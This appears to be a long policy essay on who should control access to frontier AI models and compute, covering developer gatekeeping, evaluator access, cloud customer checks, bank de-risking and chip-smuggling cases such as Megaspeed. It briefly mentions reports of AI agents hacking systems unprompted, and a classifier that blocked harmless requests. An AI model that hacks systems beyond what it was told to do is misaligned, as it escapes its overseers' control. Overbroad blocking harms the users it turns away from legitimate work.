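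Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases under a transparent and fair process set out in law, and says the 12 June order did not meet that standard. President Trump had signed an executive order on AI on 2 June. According to News Anyway, it lets companies volunteer their most advanced models for government review up to 30 days before release. Congress had not created a compulsory process with published criteria or a right of appeal, so the developer's control over access depended partly on informal requests and private letters.

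### A developer that polices its own customers

A developer earns money from the customers it is supposed to screen. Anthropic charges for Mythos 5.2 by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Its prices begin at $8 for every million tokens a customer sends to the model (input) and $40 for every million it gets back (output). At those prices, a security company that used 10 billion input tokens and 1 billion output tokens a month would pay $120,000 a month, or about $1.4 million a year. A developer that turned the company away would lose that revenue, and a competitor might accept the company as a customer.

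Reddie makes a broader version of this objection. As governments try to control how people use AI, they leave companies to monitor users, judge their intentions and decide when to intervene. Companies may have expertise that governments lack, but their commercial incentives do not necessarily match the public interest.

The developer also decides how cautious its safeguards should be. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company released the model with a very broad biology classifier, then narrowed it with advice from inside and outside experts. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Blocking too much at first was cautious, but Anthropic both benefited from the earlier release and decided when to relax the restrictions.

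A developer that vets its customers also gains power over their rivals. JPMorganChase, for instance, could use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in its software before most other banks could. A private company chose the first group, and a bank left out of it had no regulator to appeal to.

Developers can point to business they have given up. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general sale, and says its 30-day data retention has hurt it with customers. It also knew that Fable 5's safeguards would frustrate people by blocking harmless requests. A serious attack using its model could cost the company far more than one customer's fees. An independent custodian might also have a conflict of interest if developers paid its fees and could switch to another custodian.

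These replies are evidence that one developer has sometimes put caution ahead of revenue. They do not show that it would keep doing so under pressure from a competitor, or that other developers would do the same. Most of Anthropic's promises to the government are also voluntary. Banks have a similar conflict of interest when they check their customers, but a regulator can inspect a bank's files and punish it for accepting people it should have refused. A developer could keep control of the weights under the same kind of supervision, which would address much of the objection.

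### Access for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators already provide some independent scrutiny by testing whether a model has dangerous abilities and whether its safeguards work. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic had the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations try to defeat the model's safeguards. Anthropic says these testers and its own teams spent thousands of hours on this. The British institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025.

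Evaluators need access to do this work, and that access can itself be dangerous. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) examines this problem for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all, including staff from AI developers. Google, which develops frontier models, supported the project.

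An evaluator can have one of three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, it can only ask the model questions and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal calculations. White-box access includes the weights, the model's design, its training data and the developer's documentation. White-box access lets an evaluator investigate more, but if the evaluator takes a copy of the weights away, there is another place from which someone could steal them.

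Hurel and colleagues say poorly understood security risks are holding back outside evaluation, because developers restrict access and evaluators then lack the information they need. They identify seven categories of risk:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities from what the evaluator learns
- tampering with the model
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure of confidential material
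- theft of an evaluator's login details
- access that continues after the work has ended

The framework gives a provisional severity rating to each combination of these risks and six types of access, which range from asking questions to using the developer's computing infrastructure. A developer could use the ratings to choose precautions for a particular test, such as giving an evaluator only the access the test requires and ending that access on a fixed date. The framework assigns each precaution to the developer, the evaluator or both. It also proposes that the industry agree on common names for levels of access and common security standards.

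This could make it easier for developers to let outsiders examine a model without sending them a copy of the weights. But Hurel and colleagues cover only evaluations by companies and independent researchers, not tests by government regulators. A developer that invites a company or researcher to evaluate its model can still decide what to show them, unless a law or contract requires otherwise.

To find out whether a developer has given the wrong customers access to a model, an auditor would have to compare a sample of accepted and rejected applications with the developer's rules and check how the accepted customers later used the model. Testing the model would not reveal this. The auditor would need access to customer files and usage records, which an evaluator of the model may not need.

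## The case against licensed intermediaries, and the safeguards offered in reply

Anyone who controls access to compute or model weights learns about the people seeking access and gains power over them. Critics argue that such control would harm many lawful customers for the sake of checks that determined criminals can evade. Much of their case dates from April 2024, when companies and campaign groups commented on the customer checks that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had proposed for cloud providers. Some comments came from industry groups whose members would have had to pay for the checks.

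### Privacy

A provider that checks its customers collects information on who they are, who owns them and how much computing they do. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, objected to this in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024). Customers would have to send scans of identity documents, and hackers might attack providers to steal them. The proposed rule covered only foreign customers, but a provider cannot tell who is foreign without checking everyone, so Americans would have to identify themselves too.

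The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) warns that officials would order providers to hand over the data, and that civil society groups and marginalised people could suffer. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents mostly small and medium-sized internet companies, fears that the rule would cover virtual private networks, which hide a user's internet traffic from third parties. People under repressive governments would then have to identify themselves or lose the service.

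ITIF was especially critical of the duty to report foreign customers who trained large AI models. It compared this duty to the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that lets US authorities demand data that American companies store abroad. According to ITIF, fear of that law led France to design a security label for cloud services that effectively excludes American firms. If customers moved to foreign providers for the same reason, the US government would no longer learn of their training runs.

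The proposed rule also had a legal problem. The Global Network Initiative pointed out that the Stored Communications Act of 1986 prohibits providers from giving the government customer information without legal process, such as a warrant. The rule did not explain how providers could obey both laws. Providers could resolve the conflict by keeping records and releasing them only in response to a warrant, an option that Heim and colleagues also describe. Congress would probably have to change the 1986 Act to allow routine reports.

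Supporters of customer checks reply that a high threshold would exempt almost all customers. A customer who rented one H100 would need about 7,900 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the earlier example. The provider would also rely on billing data it already has and would not read the customer's files. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected that providers cannot see whether a customer is training an AI model, and asked Commerce to let providers accept the customer's word. A provider could accept the customer's description and look more closely only if the bill didn't match it.

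Billing data can still be sensitive. A competitor or an intelligence agency could infer from a sudden rise in chip-hours that a developer had started training its next model. Providers could reduce this risk by deleting the records after a fixed period and limiting which employees can see them.

The promise of a high threshold may also be hard to keep. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from Google DeepMind, argues that AI systems increasingly gain abilities after training, for example when users give a model more computing time or better software tools. In one case it cites, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. The paper lists oversight of cloud services among the possible responses. To detect dangerous uses of existing models, a government would have to monitor much smaller rentals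 than it would to detect new training runs, and BIS's November 2026 limit is already down to about 758 H100s. The privacy safeguard would be stronger if officials needed the legislature's approval to lower the threshold.

Governments could also collect information about data centres instead of their customers. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. These disclosures might expose a hidden cluster without revealing who rents it, but a government looking for a barred customer would still need customers' names.

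### Exclusion

Regulators punish banks for accepting the wrong customer but seldom for refusing a lawful one. Banks sometimes respond by closing the accounts of a whole group of customers instead of assessing each one, a practice known as de-risking.

A compute provider could face the same incentive. Suppose it would make a profit of $5,000 a year from a small start-up with foreign investors, but thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the start-up is a front for a barred company, in which case penalties and legal costs would come to $50 million. The expected cost is $50,000, so the provider turns the start-up away, even though 999 out of 1,000 such customers are lawful. A thorough check might cost $4,500 and reduce the chance to 1 in 10,000, but the expected cost, including the check, would be $9,500, which is still more than the profit. The provider would pay for the same check on a customer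 worth $1 million a year.

Evidence from banking suggests that de-risking is common. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated from a survey that 80% of banks near the Mexican border had closed accounts between 2014 and 2016 for reasons related to money-laundering risk, and that 80% had limited or refused accounts for customers they considered high-risk. These figures are shares of banks, so they do not show how many customers were affected. Some closures were probably justified, since the law is meant to keep criminals out.

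De-risking also affects whole countries. Banks make many international payments through correspondent accounts, which they hold for one another. In a World Bank survey published in 2015, about half of the national banking authorities and 75% of the large international banks reported a decline in these relationships. Money-laundering rules were one of several causes, and low profits were another.

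In a 2017 study for the Charity & Security Network, about two-thirds of US charities working abroad reported difficulties with banks. Delayed transfers were more common than account closures, affecting about 37% of the charities compared with about 6%. For an AI start-up, a delay could be nearly as damaging as a refusal if a competitor released a model first.

The customers most likely to lose access to compute are small ones that are expensive to check, such as young companies with complicated ownership, research groups with foreign funders, and resellers. Under the November 2026 rule, chip suppliers have to ask operators who owns their customers, which gives operators a particular reason to avoid companies with Chinese investors. The rule would allow a Singaporean start-up with one Chinese shareholder to rent just 50 chips, but an operator might turn it down to avoid the paperwork. Anthropic's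 worldwide shutdown of two models in June 2026 was an extreme case of the same problem.

Proponents of customer checks can offer three protections: reasons, appeals and a duty to serve. Britain has introduced rules that generally require banks to give customers 90 days' notice and specific reasons before closing an account. The European Union gives legal residents a right to a basic payment account. Both allow exceptions to prevent crime, so they help least when the bank suspects the customer.

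A compute provider that refused a customer could say which document was missing. If the refusal relied on secret intelligence, an independent reviewer with security clearance could examine the evidence. Appeals would need to be decided within days, because a start-up might run out of money while it waited. Government refusals are harder to appeal. A company can ask the Commerce Department to reconsider a refused export licence, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts these decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies.

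A duty to serve could forbid providers from refusing small rentals on AI safety grounds unless they had specific evidence against the customer. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition asked for a safe harbour, which would protect a provider from penalties if it had followed a published list of steps. In the example, the provider would then pay only for the $4,500 check and make a $500 profit, so it would have a reason to accept the start-up.

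### Competition

Compliance has fixed costs that large companies can spread over more customers. One member of the Internet Infrastructure Coalition estimated that a smaller provider would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up the checks proposed in 2024. A cost of $1 million comes to $5,000 per customer for a provider with 200 customers and $5 per customer for one with 200,000. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) also called such checks costly, especially for small businesses.

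The cost of each check is disputed. Commerce estimated that a check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The coalition cited a 2022 survey by Fenergo, which sells compliance software, in which global banks spent $500 to $4,500 and 31 to 210 days on each review. These figures are a poor guide to the cost of checking someone who wants to host a blog. They are more relevant to a company that wants 10,000 chips, but at $2 per chip-hour, that company would pay $4,500 in rent about every 14 minutes. Cost is therefore a serious objection to checking every cloud customer, but not to checking only the largest.

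The largest providers could also learn about their competitors through customer checks. Google, Amazon and Microsoft rent out compute and also develop AI models. A rival developer that rented from one of them would have to disclose its owners and its reasons for needing the chips, and its bills would show the size of its training runs. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition raised a similar concern about resellers, which might have to give their customers' details to the company that owned the servers. That company could then offer those customers a better price.

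A provider could keep the compliance team's files from its AI researchers and sales staff, but outsiders would find this hard to verify. Customers might have more confidence in a separate firm that ran the checks and told the provider only whether each customer had passed. Small providers could share such a firm and split the fixed cost. The Institute for Security and Technology favoured a related idea, a consortium whose members might have been exempt from the identity checks. The largest members could dominate a consortium, so newcomers would need a right to join on published terms.

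Licences can favour some companies directly. Under the November rule, a Brazilian data-centre company must wait for a licence, while an American competitor in the same city can receive its chips without one. The location of a buyer's headquarters is only a rough indication of whether the buyer will pass chips on to prohibited users.

### Concentration of power

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard worries more about who would be left with access to powerful AI than about the cost of controls. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responds to a white paper proposing safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of the most advanced models. Howard argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never cause harm, just as nobody can for a computer or a pen. In his view, a regulator that insisted on safety would therefore let the public use only a restricted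 service, such as a chatbot.

The developer's staff would keep the full model, so they could study and modify its weights and use it to build the next model faster than outsiders could. Howard thinks this advantage would grow until a few companies became more powerful than any state. People who wanted that power would try to steal the weights or find jobs at the companies and agencies that controlled them. An unelected licensing board that decided who could build advanced AI might become the most powerful group in the world.

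Howard would regulate how people use AI. He would hold people liable for harm they cause with a model, require companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and require safety checks before some of these connections. He also favours open models, because many more experts could then use them to find and counter threats.

Howard's argument applies most strongly to proposals under which chips would run only approved models. It is weaker against customer checks at compute providers, since a developer that has identified itself can still build what it likes. Custody could reduce a developer's power if several independent parties had to agree before anyone used the weights. But without a rule requiring such agreement, developers of closed models would keep the privileged access they already have, which is what worries Howard.

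Howard's alternative also assumes that a model can do no harm until someone uses it. In Steele (2026), *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Graham Steele, a former US Treasury official, mentions recent reports of AI agents hacking computer systems without being told to. If an agent did this during a developer's own tests, rules about finished products would come too late. Liability would also do little to deter a criminal whom nobody could identify, or a company that could not pay for the damage.

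A government that controls access may concentrate power too. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Louise Marie Hurel's commentary on the June 2026 order against Anthropic, warns that a small group of officials and companies increasingly decides, in the name of national security, who may use advanced models. For example, the threshold for choosing models for voluntary review under President Trump's 2 June executive order is classified. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to models, but its powers to do so are published in the AI Act.

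Hurel accepts that some restrictions are reasonable, but she objects that outsiders cannot judge the criteria and that the people they exclude have no clear recourse. She also thinks a government can more easily pressure companies that negotiate separately, because each depends on official goodwill. Countries that lose access may build their own models or turn to Chinese open-weight ones. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, already builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

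She proposes shared standards, with published criteria for starting a review and choosing trusted partners. Officials would get only the access they needed, for a limited time. She asks, for example, whether 30 days of early access is the minimum for a security review or simply what the two sides could agree on. These standards could also limit a licensed custodian, which might otherwise do whatever the government asked in order to keep its licence.

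### Supervising the intermediary

The main answer to fears about an intermediary's power is to have someone supervise it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), compared seven US systems for enforcing security standards in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that the systems worked less well when they lacked capable leadership, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance or a means of enforcement.

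The study then set out four approaches for AI developers. Its ratings are judgements, and they concern how well developers would protect their systems, not how well custodians would control access:

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High |
| Approval to sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
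| Industry-led certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation with government | Low | Low | Low |

Under government-enforced standards, Congress would create an agency that could inspect companies, try to break into their systems and suspend their operations. For a custodian, this would amount to a government licence. The agency could check whether the custodian had released keys to the wrong people or refused people entitled to them.

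Under certification, a custodian would pay an independent auditor to examine its security, and an industry consortium would publicly list the custodian if it passed. The consortium could later remove it from the list, but an uncertified custodian could keep trading unless the law required certification. Certification would be quicker to set up than a new agency, and industry experts could help write realistic standards. However, a consortium that needs members has a reason to keep its standards low.

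Public and private bodies both supervise American brokerage firms. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded mainly by the industry, writes rules for brokers, examines them and can expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees FINRA and must approve most changes to its rules.

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit their models for tests up to 30 days before release. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Three days later, Bloomberg's *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*, by Eastland and Cook, reported that the White House was reviewing a plan that Treasury Secretary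 Scott Bessent had helped develop for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Officials had not decided how to fund the regulator, what tests it would run or what role the SEC would play.

Both proposals concern model safety, and neither would license custodians or check who rents compute, although a body of this kind could take on those jobs later. In September, Steele was still discussing such a body as one option among several. He thinks it could do part of the work but should never replace public regulation, and he warns against rules that lock in the position of a few existing companies.

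The Council on Foreign Relations compares industry funding to the credit-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated their debt. FINRA gives public representatives a majority on its board, but they can develop conflicts of interest too. An AI body would also hold secrets that no financial regulator has. It would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies because it would test every leading model before release.

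The council recommends separating the body's functions and funding. Money from outside the industry would pay for writing the safety standards, while AI companies could pay for shared testing tools. If the same separation applied to custody, neither the custodian nor the developers paying it would write the conditions for releasing a key.

The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA* describes a bill that would move FINRA's powers to the SEC. The bill's sponsor, Representative Lisa McClain, objects that investors have to take their disputes to arbitration run by the industry. But the SEC lost hundreds of employees in 2025 and might struggle to take over the thousands of examinations FINRA carries out each year. Customers of an AI custodian could have a complaint similar to McClain's if a body run by the industry heard their appeals.

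Government licensing seems the best fit for a custodian that must sometimes refuse the companies that pay it, because licensing does not depend on those companies' consent. Independent auditors could still do much of the technical inspection. None of these arrangements would protect users from the government, so an independent court would also need the power to overturn the government's decisions.

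### Who would pay for mistakes

If a custodian went bankrupt, owners who had kept title could reclaim their chips, but missing chips would be a harder problem. When an American brokerage fails, an industry-funded scheme covers missing cash and securities up to $500,000 per customer. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example cost $300 million, so their owner would need private insurance or a custodian with enough capital to cover the loss.

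Stolen weights could harm people who had never dealt with the custodian. If someone used the weights to attack a hospital, victims who sued the custodian would have to prove that the weights came from it and that the attack would have failed without them. Even if they won, the custodian might not be able to pay.

The United States deals with a similar risk in nuclear power through the Price-Anderson Act. Each operator must buy insurance for its own reactors, and if the damages from an accident exceed that coverage, all the operators contribute to a shared fund. The law caps their total liability, and Congress decides what to do about any further losses. A similar fund would give AI custodians a reason to care about one another's security. With only a few members, though, it might not hold enough money, and insurers would have little experience on which to base premiums.

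Wrongful refusals would be smaller mistakes but probably more frequent. An annual fee of 0.1% of the chips' price would earn a custodian $300,000 from the buyer in the example, less than the $480,000 in rent that the buyer would lose on each day of a mistaken shutdown.

US law protects banks from lawsuits over the suspicious transactions they report. ITIF complained that the proposed cloud rule gave providers no such protection, and the Global Network Initiative noted that the rule could make individual senior managers liable for some failures. Protection from lawsuits would make an intermediary more willing to act on a suspicion, but innocent customers would then bear the harm from its mistakes.

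The law could divide the cost of a wrongful refusal by time. For example, a custodian acting in good faith might owe nothing for the first three days, while it investigated. After that, a fund financed by licence fees could compensate the customer, and the custodian would repay the fund if it had been careless. The buyer in the example would still lose about $1.4 million before compensation began.

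## Whether customer checks find the real customer

Supporters of customer checks assume that a compute provider can usually find out who is behind an order. Critics reply that the people worth catching will hide behind a company or another person, so the checks will mostly identify honest customers. Researchers have tested this in finance by posing as risky customers and recording which firms asked who they were.

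### Undercover tests of company-formation agents

Company-formation agents set up companies for a fee, including shell companies, which have no real business but can hold bank accounts and own property. Most shell companies have lawful uses, but one with an untraceable owner is useful for laundering money or evading sanctions. Financial Action Task Force (FATF) standards therefore require that authorities be able to find the owner. In practice, this depends on the agent asking for identification.

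Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, tested whether agents who set up shell companies check their customers' identities. They posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 agents in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted a shell company for ordinary reasons, such as limiting liability and keeping business confidential, and asked which documents the agent required. Some consultants seemed harmless, while others had profiles that suggested corruption or terrorist financing. The researchers assigned the profiles at random, so they could attribute differences in the replies to the profiles.

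Agents did not ask for proper identification in 48% of the replies, and in 22% they did not ask for any identity documents. One agent offered to form a company anonymously for an extra $25 when replying to a customer whose profile suggested terrorist financing.

Formation agents were less likely to answer suspicious customers. But when they answered customers who appeared corrupt, they asked for certified documents less often than they did with harmless customers. Telling agents about the rules did not make them more likely to comply, even when the email mentioned penalties. Offering to pay extra to avoid the rules made them less likely to comply. This is a concern for compute because a customer who wants 10,000 chips can offer a provider far more money than a formation agent would earn.

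Agents in tax havens followed the rules more often than agents in rich countries such as the United States and Britain, and several countries that regulate these agents had near-perfect records. EGAP's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, a summary of the research, concludes that compliance seems to depend on how closely governments regulate and audit the agents. This finding supports licensing the firms that check customers. The evidence for it is weaker than the rest of the experiment, though, because the researchers could not assign regulation at random, and countries that regulate agents may differ in other ways that affect compliance.

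Stricter laws alone seem to achieve less. A larger team repeated the test in 2020–21 and compared the results with changes in the law. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that countries had tightened their rules over the decade, but agents were no better at identifying owners and may have become worse.

An agent can also collect a genuine passport from the wrong person, such as a nominee, who lends their name to a company that another person controls. The World Bank's *Signatures for Sale* (2022) reports that in 14% of active replies to emails like these, the agent suggested a nominee arrangement without being asked.

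### The same test on banks

Many formation agents are tiny businesses that nobody supervises. Banks are a better comparison for a licensed compute provider because they have compliance departments and can face fines of billions of dollars.

In a second experiment, reported in *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021), Findley, Nielson and Sharman used 12 shell companies of their own. Companies from Australia and New Zealand were the low-risk comparison. Others came from tax havens, from Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh to suggest corruption, and from Pakistan to suggest terrorist financing. The researchers approached about 5,000 banks a total of 15,563 times to ask how to open an account. They also varied the emails, insisting in some on keeping the owner's identity secret, and put the company's business at $500,000, $3 million or $30 million.

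The banks answered 22.7% of the emails. They refused more often when the customer demanded secrecy or came from Pakistan, but banks willing to open an account did not check risky customers more thoroughly than safe ones. The amount of business made no significant difference. Most of the 116 scholars whom the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected banks to be much more sensitive to risk. The summary of the published version, *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024), says that banks "only marginally differentiated" between high- and low-risk companies, if at all.

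About a third of the replies that asked for identity documents did not specify that they had to be the owner's, so the passport of the representative who wrote the email would have been enough.

The researchers think bank staff follow standard scripts. Asking every customer for a passport is easy, but finding out whether its holder controls the company requires judgement. Officials at the FATF have made similar complaints. In 2019 its executive secretary, David Lewis, said that the preventive measures expected of banks had a "100% failure rate" and that the work too often became box-ticking.

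The experiment has limits as a guide to compute. About 75% of the banks had ignored an innocuous email that the researchers sent beforehand, so most of the silence probably came from banks that don't answer strangers. The replies show only what a bank asked for at first contact, and it might have asked for more before opening an account. A provider negotiating a large chip order has more chances to notice something odd, but if it checked only the negotiator's passport, it would make the same mistake as a third of those banks.

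### What banks miss, and what they deter

Banks can also miss criminals they have already accepted as customers. In October 2024 the US arm of Canada's TD Bank pleaded guilty to criminal charges, and the bank agreed to pay about $3 billion to US authorities. According to the Justice Department, the bank's automated system had failed to monitor $18.3 trillion of customer activity over about six years, and three money-laundering networks had moved more than $670 million through its accounts.

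One launderer moved more than $470 million through TD's branches and gave employees gift cards worth over $57,000. The bank reported many of his large cash deposits to the government, as the law requires, but more than 500 of those reports failed to name him as the person making the deposit.

*Anti-money laundering* (Pol, 2020) concludes that anti-money-laundering policy as a whole has less than a 0.1% impact on criminal finances, and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what the authorities recover. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the figures behind this estimate: criminals generate about $3 trillion a year, the authorities intercept about $3 billion, and banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance. Pol cautions that the data are poorly validated.

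Even if the figures are right, they do not measure how much crime the checks prevent. Suppose criminals would move $4 trillion a year through banks without the checks, but move only $3 trillion because of them. The authorities would still intercept $3 billion, or 0.1% of the money moved, although the checks had kept $1 trillion out of the banks. The interception rate would be the same if the checks deterred nobody and criminals wanted to move only $3 trillion in the first place.

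Pol argues in his paper that governments should judge the system by how much crime it prevents, and he criticizes them for never setting measurable targets for this. He does not claim that seizures are the right measure of success. In The Conversation, he also objects to official measures that count prosecutions, because these show how busy the authorities are, not whether crime has fallen. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, consider the system expensive and apparently far from effective, but they say its effectiveness is hard to measure.

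A compute scheme would have the same problem. If a barred company never tried to rent chips because it expected a refusal, the scheme would have worked, but its statistics would show no reports or seizures. The statistics would be the same if the checks were useless and detected nobody.

### How many AI chips are diverted

Diversion occurs when goods reach a user or country that export rules do not allow. Estimates for AI chips are very uncertain. In 2025, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. At the $30,000 per chip assumed earlier, 140,000 chips would cost $4.2 billion.

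According to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*, the US Justice and Commerce departments said in November 2026 that they had charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. That total is based on charges rather than convictions and covers only the cases investigators found, so it doesn't measure how many chips were smuggled in total.

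Strohm and Shepard, in *Two Chinese nationals held in US for smuggling Nvidia AI chips*, describe one of the earlier cases. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm* and Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* mention others, including one in Taiwan:

| Date | Accused | Allegation |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Two people who ran ALX Solutions, a California company | Exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China without licences |
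| March 2026 | Three people tied to the server maker Super Micro Computer | Diverting $510 million worth of servers to China |
| August 2026 | Nine people in Taiwan, including an Nvidia employee | Planning to smuggle 74 servers into China |
| Reported in November 2026 | A man in California | Smuggling more than $300 million worth of chips to China |

The ALX case suggests that ordinary financial checks could catch some diversion. According to the Justice Department, the company sent at least 20 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia but never received payment from them. The money came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024. A firm that compared its payers with its delivery recipients would have had a reason to investigate.

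The Taiwanese case is harder to prevent with a customer check, because one of the accused worked for the chip designer. Some barred buyers also seem to have obtained chips without much secrecy. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reports that universities under US restrictions appear in procurement records.

### The Megaspeed case

The most prominent case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI computing power. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* traces the company to 2023, when 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, created a unit in Singapore. Megaspeed has since acquired $4.6–4.8 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*. The hardware includes more than 136,000 graphics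 chips, over 13 times the 10,000-chip order in the earlier examples.

*Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (ETV Bharat, 2026) summarises a chronology published by the Justice and Commerce departments. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 for possible export violations, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to the company. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents and Singapore police carried out an on-site check and interviewed Alice Huang, who then led the company. The Justice Department took over the criminal investigation.

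Shipments appear to have continued after Nvidia's ban. The New York Times found shipping records for more than $800 million worth of Nvidia hardware that reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary between October 2025 and February 2026, Korea JoongAng Daily reports. Bloomberg found $787 million worth of imports after the ban, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). The two figures may cover many of the same shipments, so adding them could count some chips twice.

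Nvidia has argued that the Commerce Department gave it permission to ship to Megaspeed, according to Tom's Hardware. But when The New York Times showed Nvidia some of the shipping records, the company did not explain why the deliveries had continued. The newspaper also reported that about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on global trade compliance.

None of this proves that Megaspeed sent chips to China. On 23 November 2026, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send them American goods and will normally be refused one. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule cites a "significant risk" that the companies are or could become involved in diversion, but does not state that any diversion occurred. The official chronology lists no criminal charges against Megaspeed or Alice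 Huang. Singapore has investigated whether someone made false declarations about where servers were going, and Malaysia is investigating whether chips left the country.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It told NPR and other news organisations that its business was lawful and that it had hired outside lawyers to investigate (*U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, 2026). It says Alice Huang left in August 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told members of Congress that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China.

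Jensen Huang has also acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. US officials disagree about evidence that Chinese intelligence had recruited her, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, and the attorney general said investigators had not reached a conclusion. China calls the accusation groundless. The affair is a conflict of interest that a separate firm checking Nvidia's customers would probably not have had, though it does not prove that Nvidia relaxed its checks.

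Another part of the case shows that identifying a customer's owner can leave the important questions unanswered. Apex Enterprise Solutions, one of the blacklisted companies, paid Megaspeed and other firms about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity in Southeast Asia. The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* traces Apex through a holding company in the Cayman Islands to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. A customer check could have found the same link, since Apex's registered address is in a building that Alibaba leases.

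Knowing that Alibaba owned Apex would not have settled whether the business was legal, because before the November 2026 rule Chinese companies could often rent chips abroad that they could not buy. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips and calls the blacklisting a mistake. Reuters reviewed 110 internal approvals in which Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in contracts. Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*, which carries the Reuters report, says the documents do not show who used the computing power or that any hardware reached China. To find out, someone would have to inspect the data centres and their usage records.

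### False alarms and the number of customers

Supporters of compute checks argue that they should work better than bank checks because so few customers need large amounts of compute. Simple arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose a check catches 90% of bad customers and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. The first column below describes a business with many customers, such as a bank, and the second a provider that checks only its very large ones:

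| | Many customers | Few, very large customers |
|---|---|---|
| Total customers | 100,000 | 200 |
| Bad customers | 20 | 2 |
| Bad customers flagged | 18 | About 2 |
| Good customers flagged | About 1,000 | About 2 |
| Share of flagged customers who are bad | 1.8% | 48% |

With 100,000 customers, investigators have to look into more than 50 people for each bad customer they find. With 200, they have to look into about two, even though the check is equally accurate.

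Part of this improvement comes from assuming that 1% of very large customers are bad, compared with 0.02% of customers in general. That might be true, since only someone with a serious plan would order thousands of chips, but nobody has measured it. If the rate among the 200 very large customers were also 0.02%, most alarms would still be false, but there would be only about two alarms, and the provider could investigate both.

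The small number of customers also makes it possible to investigate each one thoroughly. If an investigation took 40 hours, a provider could investigate all 200 customers in 8,000 hours, a year's work for four or five people. Investigating 100,000 customers would occupy more than 2,000 people for a year. Banks may rely on scripts because they have too many customers to investigate this thoroughly, but a compute provider with 200 large customers would not have that constraint.

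### How front companies weaken the advantage

A front company acts for somebody else while appearing to act for itself. Front companies weaken the advantage of having few customers in three ways.

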